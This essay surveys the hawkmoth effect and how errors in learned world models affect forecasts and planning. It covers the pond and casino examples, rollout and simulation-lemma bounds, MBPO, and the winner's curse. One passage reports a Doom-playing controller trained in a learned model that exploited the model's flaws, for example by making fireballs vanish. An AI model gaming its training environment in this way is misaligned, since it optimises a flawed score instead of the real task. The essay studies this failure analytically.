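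On this view, structural error is worse than chaos. A forecaster with perfect dynamics and imprecise observations cannot predict exactly what a chaotic system will do, but can still give correct probabilities by running the model from an ensemble of possible starting states. This doesn't work if the dynamics are wrong, because every member of the ensemble follows the same wrong rule.

### Two equations for a fish pond

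Frigg and colleagues make their case with a story about an all-knowing demon and two apprentices. The Senior Apprentice knows the true dynamics but cannot observe the starting state exactly. The Freshman Apprentice has the same imprecise observations and a slightly wrong equation. Both forecast the number of fish in a pond from week to week, as a fraction r of the most that the pond can hold. The Freshman uses the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos:

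r′ = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule, which the paper calls the quartic map, is

r′ = (1 − ε)4r(1 − r) + ε(16/5)r(1 − 2r² + r³), with ε = 0.1

The two rules are closer than they look. If u is the Freshman's forecast, 4r(1 − r), the true rule simplifies to r′ = u − 0.02u(1 − u). The Freshman is exactly right when he forecasts an empty or full pond, and his largest error, 0.005 too high, occurs when he forecasts a half-full one. Most of this error is structural in the strict sense. Changing the 4 in his equation to the best value, about 3.986, would only lower his largest one-step error from 0.005 to 0.0034.

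To compare the forecasts, Frigg and colleagues drew a true starting state at random, placed 1,024 ensemble members around it and ran them forward under both rules. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal bins and counted the members in each. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they barely overlapped, and the true state lay in a region that the Senior considered likely and the Freshman very unlikely. Giving the Freshman the exact starting state did not help, because the two rules soon produced different states from the same start.

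Frigg and colleagues repeated the test from 2,048 random starting states and found that large mismatches were common. They measured the mismatch after eight weeks by relative entropy, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and could reach about 10.4 in this set-up. Only about a quarter of the pairs agreed well, and almost half scored 7 or more, comparable to the first pair's 8.23.

At weeks 16 and 32, the Freshman's probabilities in the first example were again similar to the Senior's, because both ensembles had spread out into nearly the same long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues see no reason to expect this in other systems. They also point out that an uninformative forecast is less harmful than a confidently wrong one.

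The forecasts fail so quickly because the model is chaotic, and small differences in it double at each step on average. If every step adds an error of size δ while the earlier errors double, the total after n steps is about δ(2ⁿ − 1). With δ at 0.005, that is 0.075 after four weeks and more than 1, the whole range, after eight. An error of 0.005 in the starting state of a perfect model would grow to almost the same size, 0.005 × 2ⁿ, so the wrong equation ruins a single forecast no faster than that error would. But forecasters usually know roughly how imprecise their instruments are and can spread the ensemble to match, while they may have no idea how wrong the equation is.

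### Betting on the forecasts

The two sets of probabilities still look alike after four weeks, so Frigg and colleagues test whether the Freshman's forecasts are safe to use at that range. They have him open a casino where gamblers bet on which of the 32 bins the pond will be in four weeks later. For each pound bet on the winning bin, the casino pays 1/p pounds, where p is the probability the model gave that bin. These odds would be fair if p were correct.

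In a game run by Frigg and colleagues, nine gamblers started with £1,000 each and staked 10% of their money in every round. The first bet only on events to which the model gave a probability above 1/2, the second on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to the ninth, who bet on those at or below 1/256. None had information that the house lacked. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money and the other two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the house £1 million and ran the game from 2,048 random starts. In most runs the house went bankrupt within a few rounds, and it never survived beyond 40.

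They do not report a comparison with a house that knows the true probabilities, but a standard result about fair games provides one. At truly fair odds, the gamblers' combined £9,000 would stay the same on average, and the chance of it ever growing by £1 million would be below 1%, so bad luck cannot explain why every house failed.

The casino example shows what happens when someone acts on a slightly wrong forecast. The forecast does no harm until then, and the amount of harm depends on where the error lies. For every £1 staked on an event with true probability q and model probability p, the casino pays out q/p pounds on average. If q is 0.51 and p is 0.50, that is £1.02. If q is 0.011 and p is 0.001, it is £11, although the probabilities differ by 0.01 in both cases. A planning agent is in the same position as the casino when it accepts a small risk of serious damage because its model gives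 that damage a very low probability.

Frigg and colleagues tentatively suggest that the Freshman stop treating the model's output as probabilities. He could treat no event as less likely than a floor of, say, 0.05, so that he never pays more than 20 times the stake. Two gamblers still made money with a floor of 0.05, one with 0.1, and none with 0.2. However, the Freshman's numbers for an event and its opposite can then add up to more than 1, so the usual rules for making decisions with probabilities no longer apply, and the paper leaves open what should replace them. Finding a safe floor in the simulation also required knowing the true dynamics.

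Frigg and colleagues do not think averaging over many models would solve the problem either. It is unclear what the set of all possible models would contain or how to assign probabilities to its members, and the models anyone can run may not include a correct one.

### The argument from structural stability

Frigg and colleagues argue that the pond is not a special case, using a branch of mathematics that studies how small changes to a system's equations affect its behavior. A system is *structurally stable* if any sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its trajectories intact. More precisely, a continuous, reversible mapping must turn the original system's trajectories into those of the altered system without moving any state far. If the true dynamics have this property, a model close enough to them has a trajectory that stays near the true one, although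 it may have to start from a slightly different state.

Peixoto showed in 1962 that structural stability is typical of systems that change continuously in two dimensions. Such systems cannot be chaotic, however. Smale showed in 1966 that some higher-dimensional systems have no structurally stable system near them. Mathematicians later proved that a system is structurally stable only if it meets two demanding conditions. One of them, Axiom A, roughly requires nearby trajectories to separate in some directions and converge in others at rates that never fade to zero.

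Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should first show that it is structurally stable. But structural stability is a property of trajectories, and their claim is about probabilities. They expect a slightly wrong model's probabilities to move away from the true ones when the true dynamics are unstable, but they call this a plausible assumption and say they know of no rigorous proof.

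### Can models be chaotic in the way that starting states are?

Mayo-Wilson (2015), in *Structural Chaos*, points out that Frigg and colleagues never define the hawkmoth effect mathematically, and he proposes a definition. He starts from *topological mixing*, a common ingredient of chaos. In a mixing system, at every moment after a certain time, any given region contains some of the states that started in any other region, however small. He then keeps the starting state fixed and varies the model instead. A set of models is *structurally mixing* around a given model if, for any chosen region, there are always models arbitrarily close to the given one that take the same starting state to that region. Two models are close if their one-step predictions differ little everywhere.

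He proves that structural mixing follows from ordinary mixing under weak assumptions, provided that the set includes every model that the data cannot rule out. He counts two models as indistinguishable if they agree on every state observed so far, differ at only finitely many other states, and never differ by more than the precision of the instruments.

This definition makes structural chaos common because altering one step of an ordinary chaotic model is enough to produce it. Suppose we change the model only at the starting state, so that its first step ends a tiny distance from where it otherwise would. The original dynamics apply from then on and, because they are chaotic, we can reach any region we choose with some such displacement.

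The altered models jump at isolated states, and Mayo-Wilson does not argue that physical laws do. Standard definitions of structural stability usually exclude such models, so a model can be both structurally stable and structurally chaotic. He also doubts that structural instability is the right counterpart to chaos, because its definitions do not involve probability and nearly all of them constrain a single time step, while definitions of chaos concern the distant future. He sees his result as a precise form of the problem of induction, since many rules can fit the same past and lead to very different futures.

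### Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg's objections

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, argue that nothing like the hawkmoth effect threatens forecasts in general. They see two arguments in the work of Frigg, Smith and their co-authors, one based on the analogy with the pond and the other on structural stability. They prove two theorems relevant to these arguments and conclude that both fail.

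One of their objections concerns how many nearby models produce diverging futures. In the strong form of the butterfly effect, almost all nearby starting states lead to rapidly diverging futures. Mayo-Wilson's definition, which they consider a reasonable candidate, requires this of only some nearby models. A claim about almost all models would need a way to measure what share of the possible models a given group makes up, and rules of change have no natural measure of this kind, as states do.

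The pond is open to the same objection, because it compares the Freshman's model with only one alternative. The final version of *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, from 2020, asks how often a small change in a model's structure leads to very different forecasts, which a single pair of equations cannot show. But the example does not depend on an unusual choice of equation, because in a model where differences double at each step, most persistent errors of around 0.005 would grow about as fast.

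The claim that the slightest structural error compromises any nonlinear model is too broad, because a nonlinear model need not be chaotic. If we replace the 4 in the Freshman's equation with a 2, the pond settles at half full, and a constant one-step error of 0.005 shifts that level by only about 0.005, however long the forecast.

Nabergall and colleagues also argue that a system can lack structural stability without being chaotic. For example, a frictionless pendulum swings forever, while a pendulum with any friction eventually stops, so no mapping of the required kind can turn the trajectories of one into those of the other. But if the friction is slight, a model without it will still predict the next few swings very well. They add that the structural stability theorem for maps applies only to *diffeomorphisms*, which are smooth maps with smooth inverses. The logistic map is not one of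 these, because r and 1 − r lead to the same next state.

The pond example fails for a reason unrelated to structural instability. From a starting state of 0.2, the true rule leads to 0.931 after eight weeks and the Freshman's rule to 0.402. But if the Freshman's model starts from 0.19807 instead, it stays within 0.002 of the true path throughout. Both rules stretch each half of the range over the whole range, so working backwards from any true path gives a model trajectory that shadows it indefinitely, staying within about 0.005 of it.

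His probabilities fail because his ensemble is too narrow to include enough of these better starting states. It must have been less than about 0.012 wide, because a wider one would have spread over the whole range within eight weeks. A wider ensemble would have kept him from making confident mistakes, but its eight-week forecast would have been of little use.

### What survives of the hawkmoth effect

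Much of the controversy comes from climate science. Frigg and colleagues criticised UKCP09, a set of British climate projections in 5 km squares, for attempting the kind of detailed prediction that their argument rules out, but said this cast no doubt on human-caused climate change. Nabergall and colleagues reply that scientists need nonlinear models to attribute the warming to human activity, so such a general argument would undermine that conclusion too. They also cite Winsberg and Goodwin's earlier point that climate projections concern long-run averages under different conditions and are not meant to depend on the starting state.

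Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms and restate their claim. They argue that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle its ability to produce probabilities fit for decisions. This claim is narrower than the 2014 claim about nonlinear models in general. A forecaster would still need to know whether a particular model is unstable and how soon the limits begin to matter. The frictionless pendulum, for example, is structurally unstable, but its forecasts may be good for as long as anyone needs them. *Climate modelling and structural stability* raises a similar question about what qualitative results from topology can contribute to modelling with mainly quantitative aims.

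The warning about ensembles is the strongest part of the argument. In the pond example, a one-step error of at most 0.005 is enough for the ensemble members to agree closely on a wrong forecast within eight weeks, and the casino loses money on four-week forecasts that still look good. The general claim that structural error is worse than chaos has much weaker support. Nabergall and colleagues accept that model error sometimes seems to destroy forecast skill faster than chaos does, but dispute that anyone has shown this to be common.

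### An agent that observes the pond every week

The original argument does not cover a forecaster who observes the pond again before the forecast period ends. Suppose an agent uses the Freshman's equation but observes the exact state every week and forecasts only one week ahead. The table compares its errors with those of a single long forecast starting from 0.2. A positive error means the forecast was too high.

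| Week | True state | Error of one long forecast | Error of a forecast from the previous week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.635 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| 2 | 0.925 | −0.004 | +0.001 |
| 3 | 0.272 | +0.017 | +0.004 |
| 4 | 0.790 | +0.032 | +0.003 |
| 5 | 0.660 | −0.075 | +0.004 |
| 6 | 0.896 | +0.075 | +0.002 |
| 7 | 0.370 | −0.256 | +0.005 |
| 8 | 0.931 | −0.529 | +0.001 |

Each observation removes the accumulated error before it can double again, so this agent's weekly forecasts never miss by more than 0.005, and the large failure at week eight does not occur.

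The agent's probabilities can still be misleading on a smaller scale. If its observations are accurate to within 0.0001, its ensemble for the following week will be less than 0.001 wide and will often miss the true state. An error of up to 0.005 will put the forecast in the wrong bin, out of 32, at most about one time in six. But the agent could lose a lot on those occasions if it has bet heavily against the neighbouring bin. This agent at least sees a new forecast error every week, so it can learn how far its forecasts usually miss and widen its ensemble to match.

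New observations also cannot undo a commitment the agent has already made. The casino's bets run for four weeks, so the house would still have to pay even if it saw after one week that its forecast was going wrong. An agent's exposure to the hawkmoth effect therefore depends less on the length of its plan than on how long it must wait before it can change or reverse each action. If errors double every week, an agent that can easily reverse its last action faces a forecast error of about 0.005, while one committed for eight weeks may have no useful forecast.

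## The view that small errors are tolerable in short plans

The agent that checked the pond every week did well with a wrong equation because each observation came before the error could double again. Much of *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which an agent uses a learned world model to find a policy that earns high rewards, relies on the same idea. Designers keep the one-step error low, and the agent plans a short way ahead, acts and observes again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a common version in which the agent uses the model only over short windows around states it has already visited.

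Two mathematical results support this view. One bounds the error in the predicted state, and the other bounds the error in the predicted reward. Both concern total dynamics error, so they apply whether the one-step error is structural or comes from limited data.

### How a one-step error grows

Suppose the model's one-step error is at most ε for every state and action. Let L, the Lipschitz constant, be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. The agent runs the model for H steps with a fixed sequence of actions, and eₜ is the distance between the predicted and true states after t steps.

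To bound the next error, consider what the model would predict if it started from the true state at step t. That prediction is within ε of the true next state, by the definition of ε. It is also within L × eₜ of the rollout's next state, because the model produces both from states that are eₜ apart. Therefore

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L × eₜ + ε

If the rollout starts from the exact state, the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps the sum is

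e_H ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or εH when L is exactly 1. An initial-condition error e₀ adds L^H × e₀. With ε = 0.01 and an exact start, the bound takes these values:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

With L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout, because earlier errors shrink at each step. With L = 1.1, a ten-step plan is fairly safe, but a fifty-step plan may be useless.

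*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of this bound that also covers random dynamics. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It also shows that L can be the smaller of the model's and the world's Lipschitz constants, since the argument works equally well with the true dynamics applied to the predicted state.

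A modeller can therefore lower L by training a network that stretches differences less. But a model with a small L cannot reproduce a real system that stretches differences strongly, such as one where a tiny change in aim decides whether a ball hits or misses a post. Lowering L for such a system adds structural error to the one-step error ε.

The bound is exact for some linear systems but can be very loose elsewhere. In the pond, one step can multiply a small difference by almost four, but the average factor is about two. With ε = 0.005, the bound is about 0.4 after four weeks, while the forecast starting from 0.2 was off by 0.032. After eight weeks, the bound is far larger than the range of possible states.

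### From wrong states to wrong values

An agent's goal is to maximize reward, and a large error in the predicted state may or may not change that reward. The *value* of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average. Kearns and Singh introduced the *simulation lemma* in 2002 to bound the error in a policy's value when it is estimated with an imperfect model.

The lemma measures error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a robot's grip fails 11% of the time and the model predicts 10%, the distance is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, over all states and policies. Suppose the model has the correct rewards and each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

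In the usual proof, the model misplaces at most δ of the probability at each step. Each misplaced share can change the later rewards by at most 1/(1 − γ), so one step contributes at most γδ/(1 − γ) to the error in value. The following steps contribute the same amount, discounted by γ each time, and the total is

value error ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 99, and the largest possible error is 100. With δ = 0.02, the bound is 198, which is more than any possible error.

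Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to double counting. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh δ of the probability at every step, so in the end it misplaces more than all of it. They track the overlap instead, meaning the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree. At least 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. On that share the rewards are the same, and the rest can change the reward at step t by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Discounting these amounts and adding them up gives

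value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) = γδ/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ)))

For the same numbers, this bound is about 50 out of 100. It can't be tightened without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. In their case, the real system stays in a good state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. The model wrongly includes a probability δ, at each step, of entering a permanent bad state with no reward. With δ = 0.01, an error of one percentage point, the model's estimate is about 50, half the true value of 100.

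The same error does much less damage over a short plan. Lobel and Parr also derived the bound for plans of fixed length without discounting. With δ = 0.01, the model's estimate of a plan's value can be off by at most 0.44 out of 10 for a ten-step plan, and by up to 37 out of 100 for a hundred-step plan.

These figures are for a single policy, but a planner has to choose between policies. The model may underrate the best policy and overrate the one it recommends, so the loss from following its recommendation can be up to twice the bound. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 that is 99.5 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. (Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight for a single policy and do not claim this for the doubled version. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight form to derive a safe planning horizon.)

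Total variation is also a poor measure for systems that move almost deterministically. If a block comes to rest at exactly 3.20 m and the model predicts exactly 3.21 m, the true and predicted distributions do not overlap, so the distance between them is 1, the same as if the model had been wrong by a kilometre. Asadi and colleagues therefore chose the Wasserstein distance, which gives an error of 0.01 m. The simulation lemma is more informative when the model gets a probability slightly wrong, such as how often a grip fails or a web page does not load.

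### Shorter horizons for poorer models

A shorter horizon reduces the effect of model error but makes the agent undervalue later rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and another gives a reward of 3 after three steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 2.91 now, so the agent should choose the second action. An agent that plans with γ = 0.5 values the later reward at only 0.375 and chooses the first.

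When the model is exact, a shorter planning horizon may save computing time but cannot improve the plan. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) studied how much worse the plan can get and identified features of the rewards and dynamics that limit the loss. But when the agent has estimated its model from data, a shorter horizon can give a better policy. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed this and explained it as a form of overfitting. A longer horizon enlarges the set of policies that planning might select, and when data are scarce, chance errors in the model are more likely to make a poor policy in a larger set look best.

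Planning with a shorter horizon reduces the possible loss from model error but ignores more of the later rewards. Suppose the true effective horizon is 100 and the agent plans with a horizon h of at most 100. It loses at most 100 − h by ignoring later rewards, and at most twice the tight simulation bound for horizon h through model error. The sum of these two limits is smallest at h = 100 when δ = 0.001, at about h = 42 when δ = 0.01, and at about h = 9 when δ = 0.05. In the last two cases the sum still allows losses of 82 and 96 out of 100. These limits are too weak to choose a horizon for a real agent, but they show that larger model error favors a shorter one.

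Jiang and colleagues' explanation concerns estimation error, which shrinks with more data, so the agent can plan further ahead as it learns. Structural error keeps δ above some minimum however much data the agent collects. An agent whose model has the wrong structure may therefore always need a short horizon, and it cannot tell from the best-performing horizon which kind of error is responsible.

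### Branched rollouts

An agent can also use short rollouts without ignoring distant rewards. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) did this in *When to Trust Your Model* with model-based policy optimization (MBPO). The agent acts in the real environment and stores every state it visits. It then picks stored states at random, runs the model for k steps from each under its current policy, and trains the policy on the results. These are called *branched rollouts* because each branches off from a real trajectory. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the total reward expected after the last step, so the agent can pursue a goal hundreds of steps away using rollouts of only a few steps.

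Their analysis shows how hard it is to justify even this much use of a model. Let ε_π measure how far the current policy differs from the one that gathered the data, and let ε_m be the model's average one-step error, in total variation, in the states that the current policy visits. If no reward exceeds r_max, the branched rollouts overestimate the policy's true return by at most

2 r_max × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)]

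This expression combines two of the paper's terms into one. As k grows, the first term shrinks because the rollouts depend less on the old policy, while the second grows because the model's errors accumulate. Lengthening the rollout by one step lowers the total only if ε_m is smaller than γᵏε_π.

The agent's data come from its old policy, so ε_m for its current policy is unknown. A cautious version of the bound replaces ε_m with the error on the old data plus 2ε_π. That sum is always larger than γᵏε_π, so every extra step makes the bound worse. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that, taken literally, this version is best at k = 0, where the model is not used.

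"When to Trust Your Model" reports an experiment in which models were trained on data from one policy and their errors were measured as the policy changed. The errors grew, but more slowly when the model had more training data. With the measured growth rate in place of the cautious 2ε_π, the bound can favour rollouts of at least one step. The argument is therefore partly empirical, because it depends on the measured trend continuing for policies the agent has not yet tried.

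In experiments on simulated robots, MBPO learned a four-legged walking task as well in 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, a leading method without a model, did in 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for the policy to learn well. Soft actor-critic learned more slowly than MBPO even with as many training updates per real step, so the extra updates alone do not explain the gain.

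These 2019 results come only from simulators. They show that short rollouts worked at those models' level of total error, but Janner and colleagues did not separate structural error from estimation error.

Later work has refined the choice of length. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) confirms that branching greatly reduces the error in predicted reward, but warns that rollouts can be too short. In the extreme case, the agent optimises only the first reward, which is why MBPO needs a good critic. Other methods vary the length from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains the agent to predict how much model error will accumulate around each state and shortens the plan where the predicted error is high. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adds an estimate of where the model is reliable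 to MBPO and adapts the rollouts to it. Both methods depend on the accuracy of their estimates.

### What replanning repairs

Suppose a robot arm has to move the block from the first example at least 8 m in 10 seconds, and again plans with a model that has no friction. The block starts at 1 m/s, and friction slows it by 0.1 m/s every second. The arm travels with the block and can push it to a higher speed at the start of any second, but avoids doing so when the model predicts that the block will go far enough without a push.

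At the start, the model predicts that the block will slide 10 m without a push, so the plan contains none. Without replanning, the block would stop after 5 m, 3 m short of the target. Suppose instead that the arm replans every second. After three seconds, the block has covered only 2.55 m and slowed to 0.7 m/s. The model now predicts a total of 7.45 m, which is less than the 8 m needed, so the arm pushes. It has to push again in every remaining second because the block keeps falling behind the forecast. The block ends 0.05 m short, which is the model's error over a single second.

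In the rollout bound, each observation resets the accumulated error eₜ to the size of the measurement error, so an agent that observes every K steps accumulates error over only K steps at a time, however long its task. But ε stays the same after each observation, because the arm's model still leaves out friction. The arm therefore pushes seven times, when a planner with the right model could have pushed harder once.

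An observation that comes too late to act on doesn't help the arm, just as it didn't help the casino with its four-week bets. If the arm could push only during the first two seconds, the block would still end 3 m short. Each choice also depends on the whole forecast, even though the agent carries out only the first part of the plan. An agent that plans fifty steps ahead and executes one may take a bad first step because of an error in the forecast for step forty.

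A related problem can occur even when the model is good. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning) examines planners that predict H steps ahead but execute only the first K before planning again. The models predict a compact code for each future state, and the planners score each plan by how close its final predicted state is to the goal. A high-scoring plan can therefore leave all its progress to the later steps, which the agent never executes because it replans first.

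When the planner instead scored the predicted state at step K, performance recovered on two standard tasks, PushT and TwoRoom. Including a cost at every step substantially restored performance on a broader set of tasks. The model was already usable before these changes, but an evaluator who looked only at the failures could have blamed its dynamics.

Better scoring was not enough on navigation tasks where heading straight for the goal is misleading. The best single score reached 26.5% on these tasks, while a planner that set intermediate waypoints for a local controller reached 78.8% to 92.7% on a held-out version of TwoRoom. Retrieving the nearest stored example was also competitive, so the model may account for only part of the higher figures. None of these results measures structural error, but they show that a failed plan is weak evidence of a wrong model unless the tester has also checked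 how the planner scores its options and how often it replans.

### Rollouts over networks of tools and agents

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* still lists compounding prediction errors among the field's open challenges, and recent work has extended the rollout bound to new kinds of model. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies models whose state is a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. For example, the nodes might be software tools and the links their dependencies. An error about one node can spread to its neighbours at the next step.

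When the links are fixed, Song and Cai obtain the same kind of bound as before, with L replaced by the product of a factor that depends on how densely the graph is connected and one that depends on the network's weights. When the model also has to predict the links, node errors cause link errors and vice versa, so the worst-case growth rate is higher than for either kind of error alone.

Song and Cai's measurements fit the bound poorly. In a graph of 50 nodes where every node is linked to every other, the estimated growth factor was about 225 per step, which would make any long rollout useless. Yet the median error on this graph after 32 steps was the lowest of the seven types of graph they tested, and it did not grow between steps 4 and 32. For five of the six models, the median error across all graphs was lower after 48 steps than after one. This is probably because the simulated systems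 damp disturbances, which the product of worst-case factors does not capture. Song and Cai do report a link between the estimated factor and the growth of errors, but in their summary figures the growth is close to zero for every type of graph. The three runs that diverged were all on a graph with a few highly connected hubs, where the factor was about 24, rather than on the graph with the largest factor.

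The effect was much clearer when the links changed over time. After 32 steps, models trained on changing links had errors about 11 times smaller than models trained on fixed links. Part of this difference is probably structural, because a model that cannot predict links cannot represent changes in them. But the two groups also trained on different data, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the better structure.

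### The worst error is unknown

The main objection to these guarantees is that nobody can supply the numbers they depend on. The rollout bound requires the largest one-step error over every state and action, and the simulation lemma requires the largest over every state and policy. A dataset covers only some states, actions and policies. Suppose a warehouse robot's model has zero measured error on 100,000 recorded movements, all on dry floors. If the model is completely wrong about wet floors, the true δ is 1 and the simulation lemma guarantees nothing.

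An average error is easier to measure but can hide the same problem. A model that is completely wrong in 1% of the recorded cases and perfect in the rest has an average error of 0.01 in total variation. If the new policy encounters only cases like that 1%, the model's average error under that policy is 1. Janner and colleagues need only the average error over the states that the current policy visits, but the agent has to estimate that error before running the policy. Guarantees under such distribution shift need further assumptions about the model or the data.

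The objection applies more to the guarantees than to the use of short plans. The block, pond and Hopper experiments show that frequent observation and short rollouts can work well without a proof. They work when one-step errors are small in the states the agent reaches and when the agent can still correct its course after seeing a mistake. Low error on past data does not establish that errors will be small in those states, because the agent's plans affect which states it reaches, and these may differ from the states in the data.

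## The view that planners seek out a model's mistakes

The third view is that planning itself leads an agent towards its model's errors, whereas the warehouse robot met an unfamiliar wet floor by bad luck. A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes this risk as more severe than ordinary prediction error, because optimising a policy amounts to actively searching for the simulator's weaknesses.

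### Choosing the best plan also selects for error

Suppose a planner compares 256 equally good plans, and the model's errors in valuing them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Since the true values are equal, the plan with the highest predicted value is the one with the largest positive error. The largest of 256 such errors is about 2.8σ on average, so the model overrates the chosen plan by about that much, even though its mean error is zero. With 10 plans the figure is about 1.5σ, and with 10,000 it is about 3.9σ.

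This is the *winner's curse*, or optimizer's curse, which *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces to 1971 research on auctions and 1984 research on managers' decisions. It makes the prediction too high but does not make the choice bad. In the example, the planner loses nothing because every plan is equally good.

Plans usually differ in true value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula whose main term, (1 − h²)Sκ, is the expected overstatement of the chosen plan's value. Here S is the standard deviation of the predicted values, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between plans, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are plans, or 2.8 for 256 plans. If the true values and the errors both have standard deviation σ, then h² is 0.5, S is 1.4σ, and the model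 overrates the chosen plan by about 2σ. But that plan is also about 2σ better than the average plan, so searching still helps.

That result depends on the normal distribution, under which very large errors are extremely rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes what happens when the errors have heavier tails than the real differences between plans, so that extreme errors are more common than extremely good plans. Stronger optimisation can then become useless or harmful. For example, suppose the plans' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the model values every plan correctly except for one in a thousand, an average plan that it overrates by 20. A planner that picks the highest-rated of 10 plans gains about 1.5 over the average plan. With 256 plans it gains 2.2, although it picks an overrated plan 23% of the time. With 1,000 plans the gain falls to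 1.2, and with 10,000 it is almost zero.

Structural errors are often not independent, because all the plans that rely on the same missing variable go wrong together. An error that raises every plan's predicted score equally doesn't change the planner's choice, but one that raises only some scores can lead it to choose a worse plan. Suppose a robot arm earns 10 points for getting a block at least 8 m away within 10 seconds. It loses 5 points if it carries the block, or 1 point if it pushes the block once to a speed of 1 m/s. A model without friction predicts that the pushed block will slide 10 m, for a net score of 9, compared with 5 for carrying, so the planner chooses the push. In fact the block stops after 5 m, and the arm scores −1.

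The planner chooses the push because the model leaves out friction. This happens with only two plans to compare and without chaos. The hawkmoth argument depends on a small error doubling repeatedly until the forecast is useless, whereas the error here grows slowly and causes harm by changing which plan looks best.

A natural safeguard is to re-evaluate the chosen plan with a second model trained on separate data. This works when the models' errors are independent, because the second model's error for that plan is zero on average. It doesn't help with missing friction, since a second model without friction would make the same error about the push. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) concludes more generally that separate samples do not rule out false gains in data-driven decisions unless the models are well specified (free of structural error) and unregularised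 (fitted without pulling the parameters towards simpler values).

### The agent that put out fireballs

Roboticists have reported since at least 1995 that controllers tuned in a simulator exploit the differences between its physics and the real world's. The best-known demonstration with a learned model is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The task is a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

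Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this network. In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all in some runs. It could also move to extinguish fireballs as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the hidden state of the game engine.

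To make such tricks harder to find, they raised the network's *temperature*, a setting that makes its predictions more random:

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with almost perfect scores inside the model had learned nothing useful. But these two rows are weaker evidence of exploitation than they seem. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fire, whatever the player does, so almost any policy gets a perfect score and the controller has nothing to learn from. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, because in that case the controller's actions affected its score.

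The experiment concerns total dynamics error, not structural error alone. Random play misses many situations that a skilled player reaches, and nobody tested how much of the error would have gone away with more data. Ha and Schmidhuber also needed the real game to find out which temperature worked best.

Similar failures occur in current robotics. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where a video model depicts a successful grasp but the real robot misses. A policy trained inside that model would be rewarded for a grasp that fails on the real robot.

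### A reversed ranking of two policies

A more accurate model might seem to solve the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues published in May 2026, proves that greater accuracy alone cannot rule it out. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π, and let J′(π) be its value under the learned model, with the same rewards. The true dynamics and the model are *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

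J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

Carrying and pushing the block are such a pair. Only the order of the values matters, so a model that gets every value wrong is still safe under this definition if it ranks the policies correctly.

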